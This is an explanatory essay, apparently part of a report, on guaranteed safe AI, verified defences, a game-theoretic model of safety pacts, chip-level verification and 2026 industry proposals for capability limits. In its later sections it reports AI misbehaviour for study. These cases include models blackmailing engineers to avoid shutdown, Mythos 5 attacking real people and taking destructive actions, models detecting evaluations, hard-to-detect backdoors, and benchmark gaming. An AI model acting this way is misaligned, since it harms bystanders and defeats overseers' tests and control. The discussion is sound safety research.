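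These tests are a strong argument for better defences, but they do not by themselves justify *verified* defences, because a proof helps only against attacks that exploit faulty software. ARIA's claim that defenders can win excludes deception of employees, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that attacks without phishing, social engineering or compromised suppliers make up 30% to 40% of the cost of cybercrime, so most of the damage would remain even if all software were flawless. It still values a robust solution at a trillion pounds a year or more, assuming the whole world adopts it.

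Verified components could also limit the damage from attacks they don't prevent. An intruder who enters with a stolen password usually has to move from one machine to the next to reach anything valuable. A verified barrier between machines can stop this, as seL4 did when the HACMS red team started with full control of the Linux side. Barriers are therefore a better starting point for verification than complete systems, and ARIA is looking for ones that operators can add to old equipment without redesigning it. In 2025, Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use in place of dedicated wires. ARIA's teams have until the end of November 2027 to build such components, which operators will then have to install.

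## What would the waystation be used for, and would rivals stop there?

Verified barriers in power grids and company networks would be an early use of the milestone. In the first ARIA thesis, Dalrymple describes a longer route, in which AI systems with proved bounds would earn money by running electricity grids, supply chains and mobile networks. This would give companies and governments a reason to accept the restrictions. At the same time, the systems would strengthen society's defences until a rogue AI could no longer cause a catastrophe. The acute risk period would then be over, and people could release the superhuman agents they had held back. Dalrymple thought the leading players might agree to wait if the delay stayed within his limit of 15 years and the bounded systems earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could earn.

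### What happens after the milestone

Carlsmith points out that every waystation leaves open what people do next. To reach superintelligence safely in his model, they have to widen the safety range until it includes superintelligence, and hold off on building it until then. Better defences widen the range, but they must also withstand the AIs people release after the wait, which could be far more capable than the rogue AIs the defences were built to stop.

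A program that provably never reveals a secret key is safe from an attacker of any intelligence, as long as the assumptions of the proof hold. Software that looks for suspicious behaviour offers no such assurance, and neither does training employees to recognise fraudulent emails. One of the weakest steps in the thesis is its quick conclusion that superhuman agents are safe to release once defences have reduced the risk from rogue AI to an acceptable level.

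In his 2022 sketch of an "open agency architecture", published under the name davidad, Dalrymple instead proposed running the bounded system only for a limited time, while people solved a more ambitious form of alignment. A longer limit would give them more time, but it would also fix some features of the world for longer. The specification would contain very little of what people value. It would limit some of the worst outcomes and guarantee a minimum, such as enough resources for everyone to live at least as well as before. Dalrymple accepted that this would not be enough forever, because a system that mainly prevents disasters would waste most of what the future could offer. He would have preferred AI systems that people could trust as moral agents, but he feared that someone would build dangerous AI before anyone knew how to build trustworthy systems of that kind.

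People leave the waystation by solving alignment in the 2022 version and by making the world hard to attack in the 2024 version, and they could do both. But only solving alignment would explain why an unrestricted superintelligence is safe, and a proof technique does not solve alignment. Bounded AI could help with the parts of alignment research that have checkable answers, such as theorems, but no one can yet write a specification for whether an AI cares about people.

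Readers of the sketch doubted that the intermediate goal would be any easier to reach than the final one. One commenter wrote that finding a plan able to end the acute risk period is essentially the same task as building and aligning an artificial general intelligence. Another called the proposal far too ambitious and suggested steering much simpler simulated worlds first, and davidad agreed to start there. He also argued that if any of his main hypotheses were false, people would find out before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. That is true if no proof can be found, since the system would never run, but a false assumption in the world model might be discovered only after deployment.

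Tegmark and Omohundro plan to stay at the milestone permanently. They would first secure nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, then the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make those chips and their supply chains. Controlling the chips could also limit how fast frontier AI advances. After that, people could deploy artificial general intelligence only with a proof that it meets agreed standards. They compare this to drug approval, except that hardware would enforce the rule. Society could still revise the standards, for example by a vote whose procedure secure hardware also enforces.

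In Carlsmith's terms, this end state would be a victory if proof-carrying software could provide the main benefits of superintelligence, and a costly non-failure if many of those benefits turned out to be hard to specify, as open-ended personal advice is today.

### With and without an agreement

Version (a) of the milestone, in which proofs are available but optional, needs no agreement. A grid operator benefits from a better controller whatever other operators do. A verified barrier protects a hospital's network from every attacker, including AI systems whose developers never use verification tools. Careful developers gain a wider safety range, but nothing slows down reckless ones. The route onward from version (a) therefore works only if the defences are ready before the dangerous systems.

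The tools might also speed the development of those systems. In the later text of his thesis, Dalrymple warned that the machine-learning part of his programme, if it succeeded, "would substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as reducing accidents. He wanted that work done at a secure site under strict non-disclosure agreements, with a review before every release. ARIA later cancelled that part, but commercial models developed without those precautions have since acquired many of the same skills.

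Version (b) would slow everyone down. Each leading player would give up income during the wait and risk falling behind a rival that cheated. To prepare for this, Dalrymple proposed joint workshops, research visits and information sharing with other countries. He was particularly interested in countries whose citizens need no special British clearance to study sensitive technologies. China is not one of them, so these contacts would not have reached one of the players whose agreement matters most.

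### The two-player model

An appendix to the thesis examines when such a pact could last. Two players each choose once between *safe design*, the restriction in version (b), and unrestricted development. Payoffs run from 0, for a catastrophic accident, to 1, for winning an unrestricted race without an accident. An accident gives both players 0, whoever causes it. Dalrymple uses these inputs:

- The risk of an accident is 0.6% with safe design and 50% without.
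- Safe design lasts ten years, during which it earns 16.9% of what unrestricted AI would earn. After that, the restrictions end and earnings are no longer reduced.
- Earnings count for less the later they come, at a discount rate of 5.33% a year.
- A player who chooses safe design against an unrestricted rival wins the race 5% of the time. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time.
- The loser of an unrestricted race keeps 10% of what the winner gets. The loser of a race between safe designs keeps 99%, because he expects such systems to serve all parties.

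The first calculation is how much value safe design retains over all time. With *γ* = 1/1.0533, the years after the first ten hold *γ*¹⁰ ≈ 0.595 of all discounted value, and the ten years themselves hold the other 0.405. Safe design keeps all of the later part and 16.9% of the earlier part:

0.169 · 0.405 + 0.595 ≈ 0.66

The four payoffs follow:

- *Both choose safe design.* The winner gets 0.66 and the loser 0.65, each with a 99.4% chance of no accident. The average is about 0.66.
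- *Safe design alone.* The player wins 5% of the time and gets 0.66. Otherwise the unrestricted rival wins, and half the time there is no accident and the player keeps 0.10. The total is 0.05 · 0.66 + 0.95 · 0.5 · 0.10 ≈ 0.08.
- *Unrestricted alone.* The player wins 95% of the time, and half of those wins end without an accident. The total is 0.95 · 0.5 · 1 + 0.05 · 0.65 ≈ 0.51.
- *Neither chooses safe design.* Half the time there is no accident, and the player is equally likely to win 1 or keep 0.10. The total is 0.5 · 0.55 ≈ 0.28.

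| Payoff to a player who chooses | Rival chooses safe design | Rival is unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Unrestricted development | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best to match the other. If the rival chooses safe design, doing the same yields 0.66 rather than 0.51, and if the rival races, racing yields 0.28 rather than 0.08. It is therefore stable for both players to choose safe design, and also for both to race, since neither gains by switching alone. Game theorists call such a combination a *Nash equilibrium*, and a game with this structure a *stag hunt*. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together, so one who doubts the others will go after a rabbit instead.

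Both players are better off if both choose safe design, but each has to expect the other to choose it. If a player believes that the rival will choose safe design with probability *c*, the expected payoff is 0.66*c* + 0.08(1 − *c*) for safe design and 0.51*c* + 0.28(1 − *c*) for racing. Safe design has the higher payoff only if *c* is above about 57%.

The players act on what they believe about the inputs, which is why ARIA wanted demonstrations. Dalrymple put the prevailing view at 30 years of research, with earnings of 3% in the meantime. On those figures, both players would rather race than wait together, and neither would want a treaty. He hoped a successful programme would change the perception to 13 years and 6%, even if the reality was better still. Those figures barely make the game a stag hunt, because joint safety beats defection by only 0.53 to 0.50, and each player needs to be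 about 87% confident that the other will cooperate.

### How much depends on the inputs

The table below shows the results of Dalrymple's formulas when only the named input is changed. These are new calculations and do not come from the thesis.

| Change | Both safe | Unrestricted alone | Neither safe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.28 | Joint safety is stable |
| Unrestricted accident risk of 20% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.44 | Each player gains by defecting |
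| Period of 20 years | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.28 | Each player gains by defecting |
| Discount rate of 10% | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.28 | Each player gains by defecting |
| No earnings at all for ten years | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.28 | Joint safety is stable |
| Period never ends | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.28 | Both players prefer the race |

In the second, third and fourth rows, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Both players would be better off if both were safe, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the unrestricted accident risk falls below about 34%, the period exceeds about 17 years, or the discount rate exceeds about 9.5%. At the two limits that Dalrymple named for an acceptable route, 15 years and 5%, defection narrowly beats joint safety, by 0.50 to 0.48. At 14 years and 5%, joint safety is slightly better.

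Earnings during the wait hardly matter in this model, because nine-tenths of the value that safe design retains comes from the years after the restrictions end. If the wait is ten years, joint safety is stable even when bounded systems earn nothing. Dalrymple's route to an agreement therefore depends much more on when the acute risk period ends than on how profitable verified controllers are.

The model assumes that after ten years, people can have everything unrestricted AI offers, which brings back Carlsmith's question. If they reach the milestone and find no safe way to continue, both players would have done better, by their own standards, to race. A permanent regime like Tegmark and Omohundro's would have to deliver about half the value of unrestricted AI for joint safety to be stable.

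The 0.6% accident risk has little effect on the players' choice. Joint safety would still be stable even if safe design carried a 24% risk, including the risk from the final release. Citizens probably wouldn't call that safe, so a pact that suits the players may not be good enough for everyone else.

The thesis gives no evidence for most of its inputs, including the 0.6%, the ten years, the 16.9%, the 5% chance of winning and the 10% left to the loser. The discount rate was the main American short-term interest rate when Dalrymple wrote, and he chose it to represent how large investors value time. But a government that cared more about later generations would use a lower rate. At 1% a year, the accident risk needed for a stable pact falls from 34% to about 9%.

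The 50% accident risk comes from a rule for choosing a probability in the absence of knowledge, which is to pick the estimate that minimizes the worst-case error. With two possible outcomes, the rule always gives 50% each, even for whether a particular bridge will collapse tonight. The figure is defensible as a statement of ignorance, but developers who think they know better will use their own. A developer who puts the risk at 10% would calculate a payoff of 0.89 from defecting and 0.66 from staying in.

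A blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reaches a similar result with a simpler model. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. Winning brings a gain *W*, catastrophe brings a loss *D*, and the builder loses control with probability *p*. Building alone has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, so a pact not to build is stable if

*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a risk above 10% is enough. The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race, although fear of losing dominates much of the debate. In ARIA's model, how bad losing would be doesn't affect the temptation to defect either.

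ARIA's numbers also imply a value judgement. Compared with joint safety, at 0.66, an accident lowers the payoff by 0.66 and winning the race raises it by 0.34, so catastrophe is only about twice as bad as winning is good. With these numbers, the formula gives the same 34% threshold as before. Anyone who considers extinction far worse than that would keep to a pact at a much lower risk. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of at least 10%. But a commenter on the post pointed out that for an individual leader, winning quickly could mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age. Such a leader might accept a high risk for everyone.

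Both models have two players who choose once. A real pact would need to last for years among more developers. If each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is only 59%. In the model, the temptation to defect weakens as the end of the wait approaches, because the full benefits are closer. If the end keeps being delayed, as often happens in large engineering projects, the temptation doesn't weaken.

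### How players could check on each other

An agreement in a stag hunt does not strictly need punishments, because nobody wants to defect from a pact that the others keep. But the players need assurance that the others are keeping it, and critics expect the plan to fail here. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes the AI analyst Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that "breakout" is too easy, since a country could leave the pact and reach superintelligence before the others reacted. The post itself calls verification and assurance the hard part.

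Proof certificates help with half of this. If two governments agree on a world model and a specification, each can run its own copy of the proof checker on the other's certificates, without having to trust the other's engineers. Partly for this reason, Dalrymple wanted the basic software to be open source, as the platform for a "global assurance mechanism" through which countries could confirm that one another's AI systems follow agreed norms. It is hard to think of another safety method whose evidence a rival could check so easily. Evaluation results, for example, depend on how honestly and skilfully somebody ran the evaluation.

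A certificate shows that a particular program is safe within the world model, but not that a data centre is running that program or that no uncertified AI is running in the next building. Inspectors can establish what a computer is doing only if they have access to it or if its hardware reports what it is running.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes such hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with all its memory and a second chip, the *guarantee processor*. This processor holds a secret key with which it signs statements about what the AI chip has done, for example that it ran only a program with a particular digital fingerprint. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature without seeing the program or its data. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a wipe of the key, and the chip can no longer sign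 anything. Designers could also make the chip destroy itself by blowing many microscopic fuses.

The guarantee processor could enforce rules as well as report on them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists limits on the amount of computation and dataset size, checks on a model's architecture, and licences that the chip would need in order to work. A version (b) agreement could add the rule that Tegmark and Omohundro want, that the chip run only programs with a valid certificate. The two technologies would then complement each other, because the certificate shows that the program is safe in the model and the signature shows that it is the program running.

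In mid-2025, this hardware was still a design. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* called the modules "conceptual" and recommended working in parallel on simpler mechanisms, such as licences that a chip can check without an internet connection. ARIA had commissioned a three-part study of the idea. The second part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), considers how much of the hardware would have to change, with options ranging from new chips with built-in safeguards, through additions to existing chips, to changes in firmware or software alone. Retrofitting matters because companies have already installed very large numbers of chips without these safeguards.

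Even perfect enclosures would not detect chips outside the scheme. Suppose inspectors account for 95% of the world's AI chips, and better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given system every year. After a little more than four years, the hidden 5% could train any system that the whole stock could have trained at the start. Under a ten-year pact, inspectors would need to find nearly all the chips, or governments would need to control the chip factories and let existing chips wear out.

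An attacker could also disable someone else's self-destructing hardware by setting off its tamper sensors on purpose, as Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge. A government might hesitate to rely on data centres that a saboteur could ruin by shaking the racks or heating the room. Milder responses, such as wiping only the key, would make sabotage less damaging but leave anyone who broke in with a working chip.

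### The limits proposed in 2026

By May 2026, ARIA had lost confidence in an early agreement, but six months later leaders of two of the main AI companies were debating one in public. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay on perplexity as a measure of intelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wants developers across the industry to accept limits based on this shared metric.

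*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model does as well as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the *loss*. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures it on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, which looks tiny for such a large change in ability.

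Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the essay. Developers would commit not to cross a first limit until the ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, because he expects those monitors to become less reliable. Further limits and milestones would follow.

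Pachocki's plan resembles a series of waystations. The perplexity limit restrains capabilities, and safety progress or better risk evaluation is the milestone that unlocks the next stage. A proved bound on the harm a system can do could naturally serve as such a milestone, though Pachocki's example concerns monitoring. His plan also requires less of developers than version (b), since they could run any system below the limit without a proof.

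Eight days after Pachocki's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". In a stag hunt, rivals can learn more from a pause that sets a company back than from a promise, because a company planning to race would have less reason to accept the setback. But rivals must be able to see the pause, and The Rupture Brief notes that the essay names no outside verifier or government overseer.

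Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with his company's loss figures and several objections. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the scales are not comparable. A limit on loss also covers only *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies that could do no more pretraining would expand reinforcement learning instead, and Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". The Rupture Brief reports from Kaplan's figures that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904. But they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, because o1 gained its extra ability after pretraining.

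Davidmanheim adds the technical problem that different models divide text into different fragments. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter. If the word is a single fragment, the model's perplexity is 4. If another model splits the same word into two fragments and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word no better. Anthropic's models use more fragments per word than OpenAI's, so they would seem closer to the limit than they are. Measuring loss per character would solve this, but the companies would still need to use the same text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

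Pachocki allowed for "other measurements" alongside perplexity, so these objections concern how to design the limits more than whether to have any. They also show that an agreement needs a measure that means the same thing at every company and that no company can improve while becoming more dangerous. A valid certificate for an agreed world model and specification comes close to meeting the first requirement, but how well it can meet the second depends on how good the specification is.

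Meanwhile, the AI development that the waystation would limit is speeding up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside evaluator, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's best estimate as 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

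The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when they include models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Most of the tasks have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI that helps with the research, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration of this kind over the next year.

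In the two-player model, faster AI progress could make a pact either less or more stable. If progress doubled in speed, a ten-year wait would cover twenty years of progress at the old pace, so a cheat could get ahead sooner and inspectors would have less time to react. But AI systems also write proofs and verified software, which could shorten the wait. If the wait fell to five years and the other inputs stayed the same, a pact would be stable at any accident risk above about 20%, compared with 34% for ten years. Which effect is larger depends on whether AI speeds up modelling, specification and installation as much as it speeds up the building of more powerful AI. So far, there is good evidence that AI speeds up proofs, but little evidence that it speeds up those other tasks.

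METR's visit was also a small trial of verification by people instead of chips. Kaplan's post suggests embedding evaluators in AI companies, which could start long before new hardware exists. The evaluators at Anthropic saw enough to reach their own conclusion. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company checking its own compliance may easily settle such a borderline case in its own favour.

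Publishing the evidence proved harder. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable because evidence about how AI speeds up research may also show how to do it. But a pact would have to reassure those same developers, and they had only METR's word to rely on. Certificates that outsiders can check without learning a company's secrets would help, if someone can first write a specification of what the companies have promised not to do.

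## How does it compare with other ways of reducing catastrophic risk?

Developers release frontier models without a proven bound on the harm the models could do. Instead, they test the models, train them to behave well, study their internal workings and explain in writing why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The table compares these methods with guaranteed safe AI.

| Method | What it bounds or improves | What people must assume | How it fails |
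|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and red-teaming | Finds failures that developers can fix, and estimates how common others are | Real use will resemble the tests, and the model behaves the same way in both | Testers miss a failure, or the model behaves well only when it suspects a test |
| Alignment training | Makes good behaviour more common, even where nobody can define harm | What the model learns carries over to new situations | The model behaves well only in situations like those in its training |
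| Interpretability | Gives evidence about why a model acts as it does | The features that researchers find are the ones that drive its behaviour | Researchers overlook or misread part of the computation |
| Safety case | Connects all the evidence in one argument that the risk is acceptable | The premises are true and the list of dangers is complete | The argument leaves out a danger, or reviewers accept a weak premise |
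| Guaranteed safe AI | Puts a ceiling on the probability of specified harms | The world model includes every relevant possibility | Harm comes from something the model or specification leaves out, or nobody finds a useful bound |

Monitoring and containment can limit the damage from a model that nobody has shown to be safe. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening.

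### Tests that a model may recognise

Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, has shown that safeguards have improved. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. But they found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Some weaknesses may also be impossible to find with any realistic amount of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research on backdoors that, for cryptographic reasons, are very hard to detect without knowing the input that triggers them.

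A further problem with tests of a model's own tendencies is that models recognise they are being tested and change their behaviour, which UK AISI calls *evaluation awareness*. In December 2026, the institute published results for a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of the runs of one test, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives a figure of about 29% for an earlier model, but on a different test, so the figures do not establish a trend.

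Suppose an evaluator runs such a test 1,000 times and sees no misbehaviour. If all the runs count, the failure rate is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as in the self-driving car example. If the evaluator counts only the 40 runs in which the model did not raise the possibility of a test, the upper bound rises to about 7%. Even that may be too low, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

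The 96% does not show that suspicion changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The model can consider a possibility without believing it, and if it is just as suspicious in ordinary use, its behaviour in tests may be fairly representative.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper therefore recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions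 that the situation may be simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, since the model may have behaved well because it suspected a test.

The finding about Mythos 5.2 weakens the case for testing but does not make guarantees any easier to obtain. A proof that covers every input would hold whether or not the model recognises tests, but nobody can produce such a proof for a frontier model. Because some models can recognise tests, the Institute for Security and Technology wants safety to depend more on releasing models in stages, watching how they behave in use, handling incidents, and requiring developers to renew their authorisation, though it still considers tests before release necessary.

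Evaluation awareness can weaken a guarantee too. If a world model contains an error rate that engineers measured by testing a frontier model, the bound depends on that measurement, which may be wrong if the frontier model detected the test and behaved differently. A small network that recognises pedestrians presumably cannot detect that it is being tested, which is another reason to keep certified systems simple.

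### Training that carries over, and training that does not

Alignment training can cover situations that proofs cannot. For example, nobody can write a formal specification of harmless medical advice, but developers can train a model on examples of good advice and the reasons behind it. Its success depends on how well the training generalizes to situations unlike the examples.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with fictional dilemmas in which some earlier models had blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Although the AI itself had to choose what to do in the test, this training cut misbehaviour there to about zero. Anthropic's own summary of the work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, adds that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test.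 By comparison, Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases.

The kind of training mattered more than the amount. Anthropic found that three million tokens (fragments of text) of advice on dilemmas worked as well as 84 million tokens of invented situations resembling the test. Training on cases like the test raised the score on that test but did not improve results in separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the score would have thought the two kinds of training equally good.

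In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on invented documents about their *model spec*, a description of how the model should behave. Two models that then received identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed. This gives developers a useful new way to shape a model's values, but it also means that examples of good behaviour do not by themselves determine what a model learns from them.

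The result from Kutasov and colleagues slightly weakens the case for putting guarantees first, because it shows that a less demanding method can work better than expected. But it does not show how likely a model is to misbehave in a situation unlike any in its tests, and someone deciding on a high-stakes deployment would need to know that probability.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability might eventually supply that number by explaining what a network computes instead of only recording its behaviour. So far it mostly helps with diagnosis. In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analyses of its internal workings indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive while it took them. Behavioural tests alone could hardly have revealed this. If the analysis is right, teaching such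 a model more about which actions are wrong may not be enough.

This supports the use of interpretability, but it does not put a bound on harm. Finding a sign of awareness in one bad action does not show that an action without the sign is harmless. The methods also need work. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a summary of research priorities from an international conference, lists as an open goal developing scalable techniques that find and fix flaws better than black-box methods do.

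Interpretability could also lead to guarantees without a separate world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest extracting a readable policy from a network and proving that the policy is safe. They think this could be easier where a good enough world model is too hard to build, but harder where the policy is more complicated than the world it acts in. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

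In other cases the policy is simpler than the world model. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 18 degrees has a one-line policy, but predicting the temperature in every room requires a model of the building and the weather. Proving that the tenant stays warm would still require that model, even if the policy were readable. A readable policy would be most useful for proving properties of the system's own actions, such as that it never sends a certain command. Dalrymple and colleagues regard the choice between the two routes as an empirical question whose answer may differ between fields.

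### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. The evidence can include test results, facts about the model's training, interpretability findings and proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues call for "a positive safety case providing quantifiable guarantees", based on empirical arguments, theoretical arguments or both. Guaranteed safe AI is therefore better seen as a demanding kind of safety case than as an alternative to one.

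OpenAI began to move in this direction in September 2026, when it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could easily become as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

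OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. It divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and release to outsiders. Before a model moves to the next stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence is insufficient. The company acknowledges that developers cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm.

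These requirements help the case for guarantees only indirectly. They do not demand a proof, but a developer who has to justify the next stage could submit a proof certificate for part of the system. Most of the argument will still depend on people's judgement. An internal advisory group, supervised by a board committee, can examine the decisions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) independently evaluate the company's models and safeguards.

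Outside assessors can notice a danger that the specification omits, which a proof checker cannot do. But they need access and time, and two competent assessors may disagree about whether the evidence is strong enough, whereas they will get the same answer if they run the same sound checker on the same certificate. A good safety case would use proofs for the claims that people can state precisely and independent judgement for the rest.

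### The other waystations

Several of the possible milestones on Carlsmith's list compete with guaranteed safe AI for money, talent and political attention. One can succeed without the others failing, and some would work best together.

A *global pause* on frontier development could start sooner than any of the others because it needs no scientific breakthrough. It does need agreement between governments and ways to confirm that everyone has stopped. The pauses so far have been much smaller. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run while it gathered more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by developers, along with government measures that make monitoring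 and coordination easier.

During a pause, inspectors would have to show that chips are not training new models, so hardware that reports its own activity would help more than safety certificates. Certificates could become important at the end of the pause, as evidence that development can safely resume. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company's plan for shared limits does not specify the exact threshold or how to pass the first check. Proved bounds could supply part of the answer. However, a pause and provable safety may compete for diplomatic effort, and a government that expects proofs soon may see less reason to pause.

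*Automated alignment researchers* are AI systems that do much of the work of making more advanced AI safe. Carlsmith is especially interested in this milestone, and a limited form of it already exists. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes how Claude, working autonomously, trained other models to do better on public benchmarks of common alignment failures. Anthropic also calls measuring the success of such research "enormously challenging". An automated researcher that optimises for a benchmark could produce training that raises the score without improving behaviour elsewhere, a problem that Kutasov and colleagues warn about.

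Verification helps when an automated researcher produces a theorem or a program, but it cannot show that an experiment measured what people care about. Automated researchers may advance fastest in formal work, because success there is easy to recognise, while the parts of alignment that are harder to check fall behind. They could also build tools for guaranteed safe AI, so automating research could speed up that agenda as well as compete with it.

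*Enhanced human labour* means people made much better at research, for example through biological changes or brain–computer interfaces. Carlsmith includes *whole brain emulation*, a computer copy of a person's brain that preserves both abilities and motives. He gives no dates but says that emulation might take a long time, so a pause might have to come first. As he understands it, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prefer this order. Mapping a whole brain at the resolution of the project mentioned earlier would require over a million petabytes of data, and a map is still far from a working copy.

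Formal verification could protect the computers that run a brain emulation, and AI systems with proved limits might help with the research. But proofs would provide very little evidence about whether the enhanced person is trustworthy. Carlsmith warns against assuming that they are just because their motives are human. He thinks people are comfortable with one another's motives largely because individuals normally can't take over the world, but a fast, easily copied mind might be able to.

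*Much better interpretability* is the approach most closely connected to verification. It would need methods that explain enough of a network's behaviour to support reliable predictions, perhaps after a change in how developers build AI. Partial methods are useful now, but none of these sources gives a credible date for the full milestone. Reaching it could let engineers find out which properties hold inside a network and then try to prove them. The gatekeeper could still work without it, since it does not require anyone to understand the AI itself.

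A *ban on autonomous general agents* would permit tools and narrow systems while prohibiting AI that acts independently across many fields. Tegmark and colleagues explain the idea with three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems with all three are the hardest to control. A self-driving car that outperforms every human driver would be highly autonomous and intelligent but not very general, so the researchers see a negligible risk of losing control of it.

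Governments could pass such a ban quickly, but it would have to cover systems already in widespread use, and developers could turn a permitted tool into an agent by running it in a loop with access to other software. The narrow systems that remained would be easier to specify and verify, so the ban would suit guaranteed safe AI. Version (b) of the milestone is close to a conditional ban, in which powerful agents may act only within proved bounds. An unconditional ban would be simpler because nobody would have to assess a world model, but it would give up more of the benefits.

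### Is a guarantee necessary?

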